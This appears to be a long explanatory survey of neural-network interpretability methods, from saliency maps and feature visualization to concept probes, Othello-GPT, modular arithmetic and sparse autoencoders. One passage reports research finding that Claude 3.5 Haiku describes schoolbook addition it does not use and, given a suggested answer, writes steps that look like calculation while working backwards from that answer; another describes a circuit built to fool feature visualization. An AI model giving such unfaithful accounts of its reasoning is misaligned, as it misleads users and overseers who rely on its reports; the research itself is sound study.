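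A feature picture comes from the same derivatives. Researchers search for it much as an attacker searches for an adversarial example, except that they start from a blank or random image and need not stay close to it. Simonyan and colleagues searched for the image x that maximised

S(x) − λ‖x‖²

where λ sets the strength of a penalty on large pixel values. To examine a unit inside the network, one replaces the class score with that unit's activation.

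The result is usually unrecognisable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain in *Feature Visualization* that the search finds an image full of fine, nonsensical patterns that excite the unit strongly. They think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, and attribute some of them to layers that sample the image at intervals, which leave a checkerboard in the derivatives.

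Researchers have added many constraints to get clearer pictures. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several because earlier methods had produced "less recognizable images". *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves. MACO fixes the strength of each wave at a typical value for photographs and lets the search change only the waves' positions.

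| Constraint | What it does | What it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalty | Blurs the picture at each step, or penalises differences between neighbouring pixels | Fine noise, but also real edges |
| Random transformations | Shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly before each step | Patterns that work only at an exact position, angle or size |
| Fixed wave strengths | Keeps the balance of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs | Patterns that need an unusual balance |
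| Learned prior | Searches only among images that a second network considers realistic | Anything unlike that network's training photographs |

These constraints are useful because someone who wants to know how a network handles photographs learns little from an image that no camera would produce. But a frequency penalty, like other smoothing, can discard detail that the network uses. With a learned prior, a viewer cannot tell which details came from the network under study and which from the prior.

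### Scoring a map by where people would look

A common test of heat maps is the pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced. People first mark the objects in a set of photographs with boxes or outlines. A map scores a hit if its brightest pixel falls on an object of the right class, and a miss otherwise:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

Related tests measure what share of a map's total brightness falls on the object, and the word-overlap score for hate-speech explanations applies the same idea to text. Other researchers ask people for their opinions. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method for making coarse heat maps from a network's last convolutional layer. It used the pointing game and also had online workers judge how well the maps distinguished classes and which classifier seemed more trustworthy.

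Suppose a classifier recognises boats almost entirely by the water around them, and a researcher has 100 photographs with a box around each boat. An accurate map is brightest on the water. Because the boxes include a little water, its brightest pixel falls inside the box in perhaps 15 photographs, so it scores 15%. A useless method that always marks the centre of the photograph scores 70% if the boat covers the centre in 70 of them. The researcher would keep the useless method and might be surprised when the classifier labels an empty sea "boat". If the accurate method had a setting that moved the brightest pixel towards the hull, tuning it for a better score would make the map less accurate.

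*A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) notes that a method can raise its score by forcing highlights on to the foreground, whatever the model does. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) calls the pointing game "something of a flawed metric" for this reason, but still uses it as a reasonable proxy when the model is well trained. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) gives this defence some support, observing that if existing methods get high scores, the classifier probably does rely largely on the objects themselves. It adds that the misses may be the most informative cases, because they show that the classifier is using something unexpected.

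*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) proposes combining the pointing game with a test of whether the highlighted regions matter to the classifier. A map that passes the second test but fails the pointing game suggests that the classifier works in a counterintuitive way. This combination would reveal the problem in the boat example.

The pointing game checks only location, so a map that people misread can also score well. If a network recognises cats from a fur texture that people can't see, an accurate map will highlight the fur and count as a hit. A viewer may still conclude that the network recognises cats by their shape.

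### Maps that ignore the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depended on the network. In one test, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, working back layer by layer from the output, and recomputed the map each time. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it still did no better than guessing on new images. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

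Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backprop, which discards negative derivatives during the backward pass, failed. Its maps, and those from a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. A year earlier, Smilkov and colleagues had found that Guided Backprop gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, although it did badly on some images.

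Integrated gradients averages the derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the map still showed the outline of a bird, but its pattern of positive and negative values had lost almost all correlation with the original. Much of the outline came from the photograph, through the multiplication. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heat maps. Someone who saw the bird's outline could easily conclude that the network had recognised its shape.

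These failures depend partly on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks in which each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed, so the tests gave no reason to prefer either. A map can also pass because it changes with the weights, yet still describe them wrongly. The original experiments still show that looking convincing is poor evidence that a map depends on what the network has learned.

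### Are feature pictures useful or reliable?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues measured whether feature pictures help people predict a network's activations. They worked with channels, which are groups of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image. Participants saw either feature pictures for a channel or photographs that strongly activated it, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly.

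Participants were right 82% of the time with feature pictures and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 gave the same overall result. Feature pictures are therefore useful, but less so than photographs found by simply searching a collection.

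Participants were not significantly more accurate on channels that researchers had picked for readability than on randomly chosen ones. This counts against the suspicion that published feature pictures come from a few unusually readable channels. It is also some evidence that most channels respond most strongly to photographs with something recognisable in common. But Borowski and colleagues used photographs with extremely high or low activations, so the experiment shows little about how a channel responds to photographs in between. Participants could also succeed by matching something that usually accompanies the feature, much as f₁ partly predicted f₂ in the correlated version of the invented example.

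In a stricter design, people see two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered, and choose which copy excites the unit more. The rest of the picture is identical, so they have to work out which part matters. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports such a study with 174 participants. Both the method of making feature pictures and the type of network affected how often people chose correctly.

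In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether feature pictures can be trusted. They built a small circuit into an image classifier that detected, with 99.49% accuracy, whether an input was a photograph or part of the search for a feature picture. On photographs, the network behaved almost as before, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. During the search, the circuit switched to a different response, which let them make the feature picture show anything they liked, including the *Mona Lisa*.

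Geirhos and colleagues found a milder version of the same mismatch in an ordinary network, where nobody would expect to find this circuit. They compared the activations for photographs of a class with those for the class's feature picture, on a scale where 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is that between photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was close to 0, so the activations for a crocodile photograph resembled those for the crocodile feature picture no more than they resembled those for a pizza photograph. Evidently, constraints that make a picture look more natural to people don't necessarily make the network process it like a photograph.

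Geirhos and colleagues also examined channels that never became active on any image in the training set. One network, ResNet-50, had 156 of these, or 0.69% of its channels. Their feature pictures looked just like those of other channels, although these channels had played no part in classifying any training image. Geirhos and colleagues also prove that feature pictures cannot reliably predict a network's behaviour without strong assumptions about the network. This makes sense, because knowing where a function peaks reveals little about its values elsewhere. They do not consider the method a dead end, and suggest building networks whose structure would make the pictures more reliable.

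### When the model behaves as people expect

User studies can favour the wrong method even when they measure predictions instead of opinions. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) studied belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Participants read a passage and a question, then predicted a language model's answer. Some also saw the ten words that either plain gradients or integrated gradients ranked highest.

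One model had learned to answer questions normally. The other had learned a strange rule, which was to find where the question's last word first appears in the passage and give that as the answer. Some passages contained a distracting sentence designed to fool models but not people. The table shows how often participants predicted the model's answer.

| Model and passage | No explanation | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
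|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model, ordinary passage | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Normal model, distracting sentence | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Strange rule, ordinary passage | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Strange rule, distracting sentence | 12% | 72% | 63% |

A researcher who tested only the normal model would choose integrated gradients, but plain gradients were more helpful when the model followed the strange rule. Participants can often predict a normal model's answer by working it out themselves, so the test partly measures whether the explanation agrees with them.

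In a second experiment, participants had to pick the better of two models from their explanations. When the worse model followed the strange rule, they succeeded 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. When the worse model was a smaller one that answered normally but less well, the rates fell to 85% and 52%. In the second case, participants complained about irrelevant words in about half of their comments on integrated gradients. González and colleagues point out that those words might still be the more accurate account of what the model used. The experiment measured how useful the explanations were to non-experts and did not show which method was more faithful.

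Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had warned of this kind of problem. The paper distinguishes "descriptive" explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from "persuasive" ones, which give up some accuracy to suit their users. Herman argues that when users have a mistaken idea of how a model works, explanations that match the mistake can score well in human evaluation. Publication makes this worse, because researchers publish the methods that score best and others build on them, so the whole field could drift towards persuasive methods without anyone intending it. Herman gives an argument rather than data, but the reversal that González and colleagues found shows how a method could do well in an ordinary user study for reasons that stop applying when a model behaves strangely.

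### Making an accurate explanation understandable

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), however, argue in *HIVE* that interpretability is a human-centred idea, so researchers need to test it on people. Their own study, with nearly 1,000 participants, produced two results that automatic measures would not have revealed. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw four predictions with their explanations and had to choose the correct one, they succeeded only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

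People can misread even an explanation with an explicit message. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, coloured the words of a sentence by their supposed importance to a model and asked people how important a given word was. The answers depended partly on irrelevant details such as the word's length. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length. Choosing bar charts for this reason is an unobjectionable use of human preference, because it changes only how well people understand the information.

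Plausibility is a proper aim once a method has established what the network does. Herman suggests first building the most faithful explanation possible in a chosen format, and only then shortening it. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, similarly recommend judging a method at every level of detail from the simplest to the most complete. For example, a researcher might build a decision tree 40 levels deep and then shorten it to 10. If the full tree matched the network's answers 97% of the time and the short one 80%, users could see that shortening the tree had reduced its agreement with the network by 17 percentage points.

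This procedure would expose much of what simplification removes, but Herman's first step builds the explanation from features that people can already interpret. If the network relies on anything else, even the 40-level tree leaves it out, and comparing the two trees will not reveal the omission. Detecting it would require comparing the 40-level tree with the network itself.

### How researchers choose methods now

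Researchers now rely less on appearance alone. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes the randomisation tests as a remedy for methods that score well on other measures but whose results do not depend on the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the random-weights test on its own heat maps.

Recognisability is still a central standard for feature pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes pictures whose activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those for real photographs, which partly addresses the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues found. In the paper's tests, ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions, could name the class for 66.6% of VITAL's pictures and 12.9% of MACO's.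 In addition, 58 participants rated how well the pictures matched a class name or example photographs, and described some pictures in their own words.

The first of these checks concerns the network under study, but the others mostly favour pictures that look like the named class. VITAL also has an advantage on them because its class pictures start from the activations for real photographs of the class. If those photographs usually show grass, VITAL can put grass in the picture even if the class score doesn't depend on it. Görgün and colleagues recognise this problem for units inside the network, and reduce it by weighting activations by their estimated relevance to the unit. They also acknowledge that the field still lacks thorough benchmarks and clearly defined measures.

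## Testing a network for concepts chosen in advance

The viewer of a feature picture has to work out what a unit responds to. Another approach starts with a list of human concepts, such as "dog", "striped" or "black piece", and tests the network for each one. The results are easy to read and come with scores, but they can include only concepts on the list.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) wanted to label the units of an image classifier automatically. They built a dataset called Broden from photographs in which people had marked scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, and tested each unit against 1,197 concepts. Each unit is a whole channel, so it has a map of activity across each photograph.

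1. Run all the photographs through the network and find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge each activity map to the size of the photograph and mark the region M where the unit exceeds that level.
3. Compare M with the region L that people labelled with a given concept. The score, "intersection over union", is the area the two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers, with both areas summed over the photographs: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.
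4. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, as long as the score is above 0.04.

The threshold is low enough that a unit can count as a cat detector even when four fifths of its active region lies outside any cat. Suppose the unit's active region covers 1,000 pixels in total, the label "cat" covers 2,200, and they share 200. Together they cover 3,000 pixels, so the score is 200/3,000, or about 0.067, which is above the threshold.

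If a unit tracks something that isn't on the list, every concept may score too low, and the unit then gets no label. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches an understandable concept that Broden lacks. The other possibility is that a listed concept overlaps with the feature well enough to pass, and the unit is named after the nearest human concept. This may have happened to a unit that the method labelled "crosswalk" and a person had described as "horizontal lines".

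Broden's list of concepts was too short even for features that people could describe. Bau and colleagues asked online workers to judge the automatic labels. They counted only units for which workers had accepted an earlier human description. Workers accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer but 37% in the first, because Broden had too few colours and textures to describe what the units there did.

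Another experiment shows that the number of labelled units is a poor measure of the information in a network. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures of those units, using a rotation that loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, although the rest of the network could be adjusted to keep its outputs the same.

### A bullring that was a sports field

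*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the method by joining up to ten concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The best longer description listed pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, and scored 0.17. The unit responded to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the closest single concept.

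The best three-concept description of another unit was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas looked at the images and recognised vertical rails, a human concept that Broden has no label for. The method had approximated it with objects that have rails. People could correct this by looking, but a feature that nobody recognised would probably have seemed a meaningless jumble.

Longer descriptions raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, which still leaves most of the units' behaviour unexplained. Mu and Andreas suggest that the rest could be noise, mistakes by the units, or concepts absent from Broden. They warn against treating a missing explanation as proof that a model does not encode a concept or a bias.

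Their results also count against assuming that a unit is good because it closely matches a concept. In the scene classifier, the model tended to be more accurate when easily described units were active (a correlation of 0.31). In a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, it tended to be less accurate when such units were active (a correlation of −0.60). The units with the clearest descriptions in that model often tracked crude cues, such as the word "nobody", which the model treated as a sign of contradiction.

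### Concept activation vectors

Broden covers only the concepts its makers chose. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that works with any concept the user can illustrate. To test for stripes, the user collects perhaps 30 pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations at a chosen layer. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

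The next step measures whether moving in this direction would raise the score of a class, such as "zebra". For an input x with activations f(x), the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where h gives the class score from the activations and ∇h is its gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to each activation. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which S is positive. If it is 0.9, a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of zebra images.

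Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This removes meaningless vectors, but the method can still test only concepts that the user has thought of.

A familiar concept can also get the highest possible TCAV score when the test misses the main cause of the output. Suppose the user of the earlier invented network, with output y = f₁ + 2·f₂, has examples of f₁ and the method finds its direction exactly. The sensitivity is 1 on every input, so the TCAV score is 1.0. Yet f₁ accounts for only one fifth of the output's variance. The score depends only on the sign of the effect, though Kim and colleagues note that one could use its size instead.

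If an unlisted feature often accompanies the chosen concept, the vector may partly point towards that feature. When Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures for the concept "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes. The vector had apparently picked up the suits or ties that CEOs wear. People can spot that association because they know about suits, but an unfamiliar feature would be much harder to spot.

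### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier used to detect a chosen concept in a network's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. Researchers have probed language models for parts of speech and chess networks for human chess concepts. Unlike Network Dissection, a probe can find a concept that is spread over many units.

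Training a probe requires labels, so researchers don't train probes for features they haven't named. A probe for a related concept may succeed by detecting one of these unnamed features. The network also may not use the information a probe detects, so researchers often change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

High accuracy can be misleading for a simpler reason, which is that the concept may be easy to guess from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input could predict:

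share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, a score of 0.6 means that the probe recovered a quarter of what it could have. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 0.65, the same score means it recovered 92%. Comparing a score with its floor and ceiling helps to show whether a good score for a concept on the list is justified, but it doesn't test for concepts missing from the list.

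### A different dataset gives a different explanation

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same scene classifier twice, once with labelled photographs from ADE20k and once with labelled photographs from Pascal, both parts of Broden. Any difference between the explanations could therefore come only from the labelled photographs.

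Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on whether it used the ADE20k or Pascal dataset. One unit was labeled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. The main reason does not seem to be that a unit can respond to several unrelated things, because the label from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other.

The concept vectors also differed between the datasets. For 32 concepts that both datasets contained, the average similarity between the two vectors was about 0.08, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, even though each vector was good at detecting its concept in its own dataset. A third method, which predicts the classifier's answer from the labelled concepts in a picture, explained "hockey arena" by "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, and by "plaything"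 and "road" with Pascal.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled photographs that resemble the network's training data. That should help, but few such datasets exist, and even a well-matched one covers only the concepts its makers labelled. They also recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, because people struggle with more. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when checking for 8, and 57% when checking for 32. A shorter list makes explanations easier to use, but using one in the original search would leave out even more features.

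### Black and white, or mine and yours

Othello is a board game in which players take turns placing black or white discs and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games to predict a legal next move. The model saw only lists of moves such as "A4", without the rules or a board, yet just 0.01% of the moves it chose were illegal.

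Li and colleagues tested whether the model tracked the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% or more for probes trained on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe, which had an extra layer, reduced the error to 1.7%. They concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

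Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels, training linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent. These probes were almost perfectly accurate. The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
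|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Not tested | 99.6% |

The pattern arises because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the current player and −1 for the opponent's. Let s be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is the product m·s, with +1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of m and s has the right sign in all four cases, so a linear probe given only these two values cannot recover the colour. A nonlinear probe can learn to multiply them, but the need for one makes a simple representation look complicated.

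The linear probes for black and white still did better than guessing, probably because they could tell occupied squares from empty ones. Li and colleagues point out that this requires only a weighted sum of the moves played.

To check that the model used this representation, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to its activations for an opponent's disc. They compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear representation of the board in smaller models, including one with four layers and a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a sequence).

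Nanda and colleagues present the case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions", though they add that the model's representation makes sense in hindsight. The rules are the same for both players, so a model that represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" needs to learn them only once. Even the better labels do not explain everything. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computed the full board, perhaps by using simpler rules that don't need every square.

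### Adding by rotation

Arithmetic is a less familiar example. In modular addition, numbers wrap around after a fixed limit, just as five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). A person asked for 70 + 60 would get 130 and subtract 113 to leave 17. The network instead turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

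It does this at five speeds of rotation: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At speed k, the number a becomes an angle of a·k/113 turns, and whole turns make no difference. At speed 14, the sum works as follows.

1. The number 70 becomes 980/113 turns. Without the whole turns, this is 76/113 of a turn, or 242.1°. Similarly, 60 becomes 49/113 of a turn, or 156.1°.
2. The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle, which are −0.468 and −0.884 for 70, and −0.914 and 0.405 for 60.
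3. It combines them using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B. This gives 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786, the cosine of 38.2°. A similar identity gives the sine.
4. For each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the difference between this angle and the angle for c. The number 17 also has an angle of 38.2°, so the difference is zero and its cosine is 1, the highest possible.

At speed 14, 25 has almost the same angle as 17 and scores 0.998, so one speed is not enough to tell them apart. The network therefore adds the scores from all five speeds. If the scores count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

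Nanda and colleagues found this method with a Fourier transform, a standard mathematical tool that splits a pattern into waves. Most of the network's structure lay at a few frequencies. Removing the five key frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved performance. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the network's method with the more obvious one of laying numbers end to end along a line, like a slide rule. A researcher who tested only for the second method would have missed how the network adds.

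The right mathematical tool can still fail if it is applied in the wrong form. Earlier researchers studying modular multiplication found a dense mixture of frequencies, which suggested that the network used a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mixture appeared because they used the Fourier transform suited to addition. The version suited to multiplication revealed a sparse, clear structure, because the network was turning multiplication into addition. Numbers can be written as powers of the same base, so that multiplying them means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

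### How language models add

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a related method in three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together form a kind of helix. To add two numbers, the models combine the helices for both into one for the answer.

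To test whether GPT-J represents numbers as a helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with one number changed. They then replaced its activations for that number with the helix for the original number, and measured how much this raised the model's score for the original answer. The nine-term helix raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full original activations and 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial. They had chosen the helix's period of 100 partly because people count in tens. That choice built in a human assumption, but they tested the helix on the model instead of trusting it because it was familiar.

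The helix does not fully explain how these models handle numbers. It did worse on division, multiplication and a simple equation than a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark also mention a rival view, that models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same circles for dates. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. Goodfire could change the month by altering the circles, but only by making them many times stronger than normal, and it calls the evidence incomplete.

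A model asked how it adds may just describe the human method. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), on the Transformer Circuits Thread, traced the computations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to ByteByteGo's summary, *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks*, Claude adds along parallel paths that include approximations, but when asked how, it describes carrying digits, the method taught in schools. It learned to explain addition from human writing and developed its own way of adding separately during training. The same research found a worse mismatch when a user asked for a calculation involving cos(23423) and suggested an answer. Claude's written steps looked like a calculation, but it had worked backwards from the suggested answer.

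### Overlooked but understandable

Neither Othello nor modular addition is a clear example of a non-human feature. "Mine" and "yours" are ordinary ideas, and mathematicians have long known how to add by rotation, although people don't do everyday sums that way. Goodfire says the circles probably seem "like an alien solution" but points out that the technique is common in mathematics. These cases show that a list of human concepts can miss the structure a network uses even when people could easily understand that structure.

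These cases also give some reason for optimism, since people understood each feature once they had found the right description. But the sample is biased, because researchers can only report a network's method after they have understood it. If nobody had tried "mine" and "yours", the published conclusion would still be that Othello-GPT has no simple linear representation of the board. The tasks were also unusually favourable, because their exact rules let researchers check every answer.

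The Othello model almost never made an illegal move, but the best linear probe for black and white misread at least a fifth of the squares. A gap like this between a model's performance and a probe's accuracy is a reason to try other labels before concluding that the network lacks the concept or represents it in a complicated way. Someone still has to think of those labels. Sparse autoencoders are attractive partly because they learn their own dictionary from the activations.

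## Tuning and scoring sparse autoencoders by how readable their features are

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from a network's activations before anyone tries to work out what the entries, or latents, respond to. In principle, it can find a feature that nobody has named as easily as a familiar one. But researchers often rely on how readable the latents are when they choose between dictionaries and decide what to do with latents they can't describe.

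### How an autoencoder learns its dictionary

Single units in language models are often hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspected that the network had more features than units, so that each feature was spread over many units. An autoencoder tries to separate the features by rewriting the activations x as a sum:

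x̂ = b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + …

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction of length 1, and each f is the strength of one latent, which is never negative. Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the strengths, to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets its weight. Suppose a dictionary can reconstruct an activation in two ways. Using three latents, the strengths add up to 4 and the error is 1. Using ten latents, the strengths add up to 7 and the error is 0.2. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.4 and 0.9, so training favours the ten latents. If λ is 0.5, the totals are 3.0 and 3.7, so training favours the three.

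No human concept appears in this formula. A feature gets a latent if the latent reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The preference for sparsity is not entirely neutral, though. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that a particular concept is usually rare in language, but a useful concept in a board game, such as a knight fork, may not be. The penalty may therefore suit words and topics better than features that are active most of the time.

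### Where readability comes in

Researchers must choose the dictionary's size, the value of λ, the layer and the text the network reads during training. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the middle layer because they expected it to contain "interesting, abstract features". They had no definitive test of a dictionary's quality, so they judged quality by the training loss with λ set to 5. One reason they gave is that dictionaries with a low loss at this value tended to have interpretable latents.

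Readability has also influenced how many latents researchers allow to be active at once. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers typically study autoencoders with 20 to 200 active latents per token (a word or part of a word), and that earlier work found the most interpretable latents in this range. If a network combined 600 features at a time, an autoencoder in this range would represent it poorly.

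Bricken and colleagues searched for a purely numerical guide, starting with the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data. This measure did not generally agree with how interpretable or sparse the latents seemed, so they instead asked "Do the features seem interpretable?" and checked how often latents were active, how large the reconstruction error was and how well the method did on toy models with known features. Only the first of these checks depends directly on human recognition. They also warn against quick judgements, since some latents made sense to them only after closer inspection.

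The examples in these papers are chosen more selectively. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their method with latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. They chose these latents because each is straightforward to interpret, and they say the selection is not representative. They analyse randomly chosen latents separately, but the Golden Gate Bridge example is easier to remember than an average over random latents.

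### How automated scoring works

Nobody can read millions of latents, so language models do most of the labelling and marking. A typical procedure has five steps.

1. Run a large amount of text through the network and the autoencoder, and record where a latent is active.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, some excerpts in which the latent is strongly active. The explainer writes a short description, such as "legal clauses".
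3. Collect new excerpts in which the latent is active at various strengths, and mix them with random excerpts.
4. Give the description and the new excerpts to a language model acting as judge, which predicts where the latent is active.
5. Score the description by how often the judge is right, and average over a sample of latents to score the whole autoencoder.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes several versions of the judge's task. In "simulation", the judge predicts the latent's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. In "fuzzing", the judge sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In "detection", no tokens are marked, and the judge decides whether any token in the excerpt fits the description.

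The score depends on which excerpts are used, because a description based on the strongest examples may fail on weaker ones. For one of Bricken and colleagues' latents, Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens that activated it strongly but only 25% of those that barely activated it. To check for this problem, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) repeated its scoring using only randomly chosen fragments, and concluded that testing on top examples did not explain its high scores.

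Automated scoring began with single units, and few scored well. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL (0.3%) scored at least 0.8 in the original study. A low score could mean that a unit mixes several features, that it follows a rule people don't know, or that the explainer described it badly. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score may partly reflect the judge's skill at spotting patterns.

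### An exact rule with a useless label

A hypothetical latent is active on a word exactly when the word's position in its sentence equals the number of words in the previous sentence. After a nine-word sentence, it is active on the ninth word of the next one. People can follow this rule, but they have no ready concept for it. The latent might help a network predict when a sentence will end.

The explainer receives excerpts in which the latent is active on words such as "because", "loan", "green", "bank" and "until". Based on the two financial words, it outputs the explanation "words about money". The judge then receives 20 excerpts, each with one marked word, and the latent is active on the marked word in ten of them. Since the rule has nothing to do with money, suppose two of these ten words are financial, and so are two of the other ten. The judge answers "yes" for the four financial words,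 so it is right about two of the active words and eight of the inactive ones, for a score of 10 out of 20.

Guessing would achieve the same score, so the latent counts as uninterpretable. A judge that could count and was given the true rule would get all 20 right, as long as each excerpt included the previous sentence. The stored excerpts that Chen examined are only 17 tokens long, so many would leave out the previous sentence. The score measures the description and the test, although researchers often report it as a property of the latent.

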